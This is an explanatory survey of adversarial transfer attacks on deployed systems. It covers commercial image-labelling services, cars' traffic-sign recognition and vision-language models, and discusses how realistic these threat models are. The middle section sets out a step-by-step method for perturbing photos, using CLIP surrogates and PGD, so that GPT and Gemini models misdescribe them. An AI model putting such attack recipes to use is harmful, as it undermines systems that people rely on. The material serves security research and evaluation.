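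Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked the image-labelling services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). They took 200 ImageNet photographs from ten classes and ran nine attacks on surrogate models that differed in design, depth and training. The 180 combinations of attack and surrogate produced 36,000 altered images. They submitted these images to the services but did not use the answers to improve the attacks.

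The services do not use ImageNet's labels. For one photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", in descending order of confidence. The team therefore listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class, based on the services' outputs for the clean photographs. An attack succeeded if the service returned none of these labels with confidence above 50% for Google and Amazon, or 10% for Baidu and Alibaba.

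The first results column averages the nine attacks over all the ResNet surrogates, using 32,400 images per service. The second covers random noise that moved every colour value up or down by about 25 steps. For each photograph, the team drew up to 1,000 noise patterns and stopped at the first that fooled a surrogate.

| Service | Nine attacks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
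| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

These rates include any errors on clean photographs. Mao and colleagues say the services were similarly accurate on clean photographs, so those errors probably don't explain why Google's rate was more than three times Alibaba's. They also warn against using the figures to rank the services, because the test covered only ten classes and relied on lists made by hand.

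Averaged over the four services, FGSM succeeded on about 21% of images and PGD on 14%. Single-step attacks also transferred better than multi-step ones in laboratory tests by Xie and colleagues. The noise succeeded on an average of 29% of images, although it used no gradients. It is unclear how much the surrogate contributed to that result, because noise this large is visible and may make photographs harder to recognise even without selection.

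The study probably understates what a capable attacker could have done in 2022. None of the nine attacks used momentum, random transformations or several surrogates at once, all of which the leading teams had used in 2017.

The researchers also tested whether three of the services could tell men from women in 200 photographs of faces. On average, the attacks made the services mistake women for men in 2.8% to 8.2% of cases, and men for women in 3.6% to 11.7%.

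### Road signs and commercial cars

An attack on a car has to work in the physical world as well as transfer to an unknown classifier. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving, and described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. Later road-sign studies that tested commercial cars tried only one car model each, but Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025).

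The team put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to stop the cars from recognising them. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the correct sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed-limit sign. The researchers reproduced three published attacks, computed each on two surrogate models, and tried them on every sign that each car could recognise. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations in three drives at 5 mph on top of a car park. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

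| Attack | Transfer rate in its original paper | Combinations that worked on cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two combinations worked on all three drives, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had transferred best in the laboratory, and its developers had reported fooling a commercial car with it, but it failed on all four cars here.

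Three drives are too few to rule out occasional success for any one combination. Even an attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 6% of such tests. But 84 failures in 84 drives make it very unlikely that these attacks often work on cars in general. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

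A sign may fool a laboratory model but not a car, partly because the car may keep signs it has already detected in memory. In one study, researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars tested still responded as if the sign were there. They kept it in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

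Laboratory studies usually average an attack's success over many video frames. But if a car remembers signs it has recognised, a single frame in which it recognises the sign can defeat the attack. If an attack hides a stop sign 90% of the time and the car has ten independent chances to recognise it, the sign stays hidden on all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). For an attack that works half the time, the figure is 0.1%. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the drop would be smaller in practice. When Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to allow for memory, the success rates of some fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

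Memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, because the attack has to work only once. With ten independent chances and a 10% success rate on each, it would work at least once 65% of the time.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it recognised its stop sign despite all six attacks, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Poor transfer to the cars' unknown models probably matters too. The low speed may also have helped the cars. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but under 5 seconds at 25 mph, so a car at normal speed would have fewer chances to recognise the sign.

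### Models that describe pictures in words

Vision-language models take in a picture and a question and answer in words. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, tested whether small changes could make commercial models give a wrong description, with no particular wrong description in mind. Their surrogates were versions of CLIP, a public network trained to match pictures with captions. The attack works as follows:

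1. Get a short description of the clean photograph from another model.
2. Use CLIP to find the parts of the photograph that the description refers to.
3. Allow larger changes in those parts and smaller ones elsewhere, with an average limit of 8/255.
4. Run PGD for 100 steps to move CLIP's representation of the photograph away from both the original and the description.

The attacker then submits the result to the commercial model without any earlier queries. The attack counted as a success if another vision-language model, given the clean photograph, judged that the target's answer was not a plausible description of it, even an incomplete one. With three CLIP surrogates and random transformations, the success rate was 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. The paper describes a sample of 1,000 photographs, but the sample may have been smaller, because every success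 rate it gives for the two GPT models in this test fits a whole number out of 300.

The choice of surrogates made a large difference. In a test of different perturbation limits, success rates on GPT-4o and Gemini reached only about 20%, even at a limit of 16/255. That test appears to have used the default of one surrogate and no random transformations.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues checked their scoring by giving 100 examples to four automatic judges. Pairs of judges agreed on 84% to 98% of them, but the researchers did not compare the judges with people on a large scale. They also give no failure rate for descriptions of clean photographs. They do give error rates on clean images for two other tasks, sorting tiny photographs into ten classes and answering questions about text in pictures:

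| Task | Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | GPT-4o | 2.2% | 32.0% |
| Ten classes | Gemini 2.0 | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| Text in pictures | GPT-4o | 19.4% | 43.0% |
| Text in pictures | Gemini 2.0 | 17.2% | 38.0% |

The attack raised the error rate by 21 to 30 percentage points, but on text in pictures, nearly half of the error measured under attack was present before the attack.

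In a medical example from the same paper, GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of 100 altered chest X-rays. The X-rays were spread evenly over four categories, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. The researchers report no error rate for the unaltered X-rays, so the 61% is weak evidence that the attack caused the misdiagnoses.

*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) defined errors differently. It altered photographs using a ResNet-50 and asked twelve vision-language models to name the main object in one word, using a specific name such as "koi" instead of "fish". A model that became less specific after an attack could therefore be wrong here, while "a fish" might pass as a plausible description in Zhang's test. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) gives selected examples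 of attacks on Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. These show that an attack can work, but not how often it does.

Targeted attacks try to make a model give a description the attacker chose. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered photograph of a pizza in terms of elephants, the attackers' chosen subject. So targeted attacks can work on fairly recent commercial products too, though these are also selected examples.

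### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals had done the same. The team included employees of Meta and security companies. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

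They also examined a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

This sample could have missed successful adversarial examples because it contained only pages near the detector's decision boundary. Such examples may lie well past the boundary, where the detector classifies them as legitimate with high confidence. Incident databases have a similar gap because they omit attacks that nobody noticed. Despite their paper's title, Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients and that they cannot prove it either way.

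Studies of deployed systems suggest several reasons why attackers might not bother with adversarial attacks. A product usually contains much more than one model. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which message triggered it or why.

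Attacks also take human time, but research papers usually report the number of queries and ignore working hours. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an attack algorithm. A criminal might well prefer the faster method. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

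Later papers have added little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than reporting a new search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could work without gradients by making random changes and keeping the best ones.

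Some catalogues list "real-world" attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. These cases show that products have weaknesses, but they give little evidence of how often criminals exploit them.

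### When any error is enough

People evade automated filters on purpose. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes pirates who crop a pay-per-view broadcast or film it from a television screen so that copyright software won't recognise it, and spammers who put their advertisements in pictures. These attackers don't care how the software classifies the video or message, as long as it gets through. Someone who wants to disable a car's sign recognition also gains from any error that keeps the right sign off the display.

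An attacker who wants to break into something usually needs the classifier to make a specific error. A thief with a stolen phone needs its face recognition to identify them as the owner, not as another stranger. Someone who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant needs it to recognize that command, for example to unlock a door. At an entrance with face recognition, the error needed depends on whom the system is meant to keep out. If it checks faces against a list of banned visitors, a banned person only needs to avoid being matched to the list. If it admits only people with permission, an intruder has to be mistaken for one of them.

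Many real attackers have goals that fall between non-targeted and targeted attacks. If a filter has separate labels for spam, phishing and malware and blocks all three, changing "spam" to "phishing" causes an error but doesn't get the message through. The attacker succeeds with any label that the filter allows. A non-targeted success rate can therefore overstate the threat to such a filter, and a targeted success rate for one allowed label can understate it.

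### Whether small-change rules are realistic

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that the usual research rules, which allow only a small change to a random clean input, match few real threats. They found more than fifty papers on defences that used these rules, but no convincing real case in which the change had to be imperceptible. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will tolerate bad cropping, and a spammer can make a new image from scratch instead of altering an existing one.

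Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This is easier than computing an adversarial sticker and works under any lighting. Designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, since signs also blow over in the wind.

An attacker may not need to change the input at all. In a "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. Many defences against small changes to inputs raise the error rate on clean inputs, which makes this attack easier. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, fooled it with things like a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

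A classifier that is robust to small changes may also fail on larger ones. One study tested Madry's adversarially trained network, then the best defence for handwritten digits at an L∞ limit of 0.3. The study left each digit and its immediate surroundings unchanged and altered the rest of the background without limit. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six queries to find an error.

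In the paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow defends part of the older approach. He and his colleagues had meant small changes to be a toy problem that would be easy to measure, and hoped that solutions would also work elsewhere. With small changes, a computer can score millions of altered images without human judges like those in the 2021 contest. Goodfellow also considers research on small changes useful for understanding neural networks, whether or not it improves security soon. But the paper acknowledges that the best solutions to the toy problem had not generalised to other kinds of attack.

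Goodfellow also disputes the emphasis on errors on clean inputs. An error that is easy to find and shared by many models may matter more than a larger number of scattered errors, because an attacker can repeat it. He suggests choosing a model based on how often an attacker will be present. If a defence loses 3 percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains 39 under attack, it is worth using when more than 3/(3 + 39), or 7.1%, of inputs come from attackers. The paper gives the same 7.1% break-even point for one real defence under one attack.

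The small-change test makes most sense as a minimum requirement. An attacker allowed to make any change that preserves an image's content can also make a tiny one, so a model that fails the small-change test also fails under the looser rule. Passing the test proves much less, as the digit network shows. The reasoning about failure holds only for digital attacks, because a faint pattern on a road sign may disappear before it reaches the car's model.
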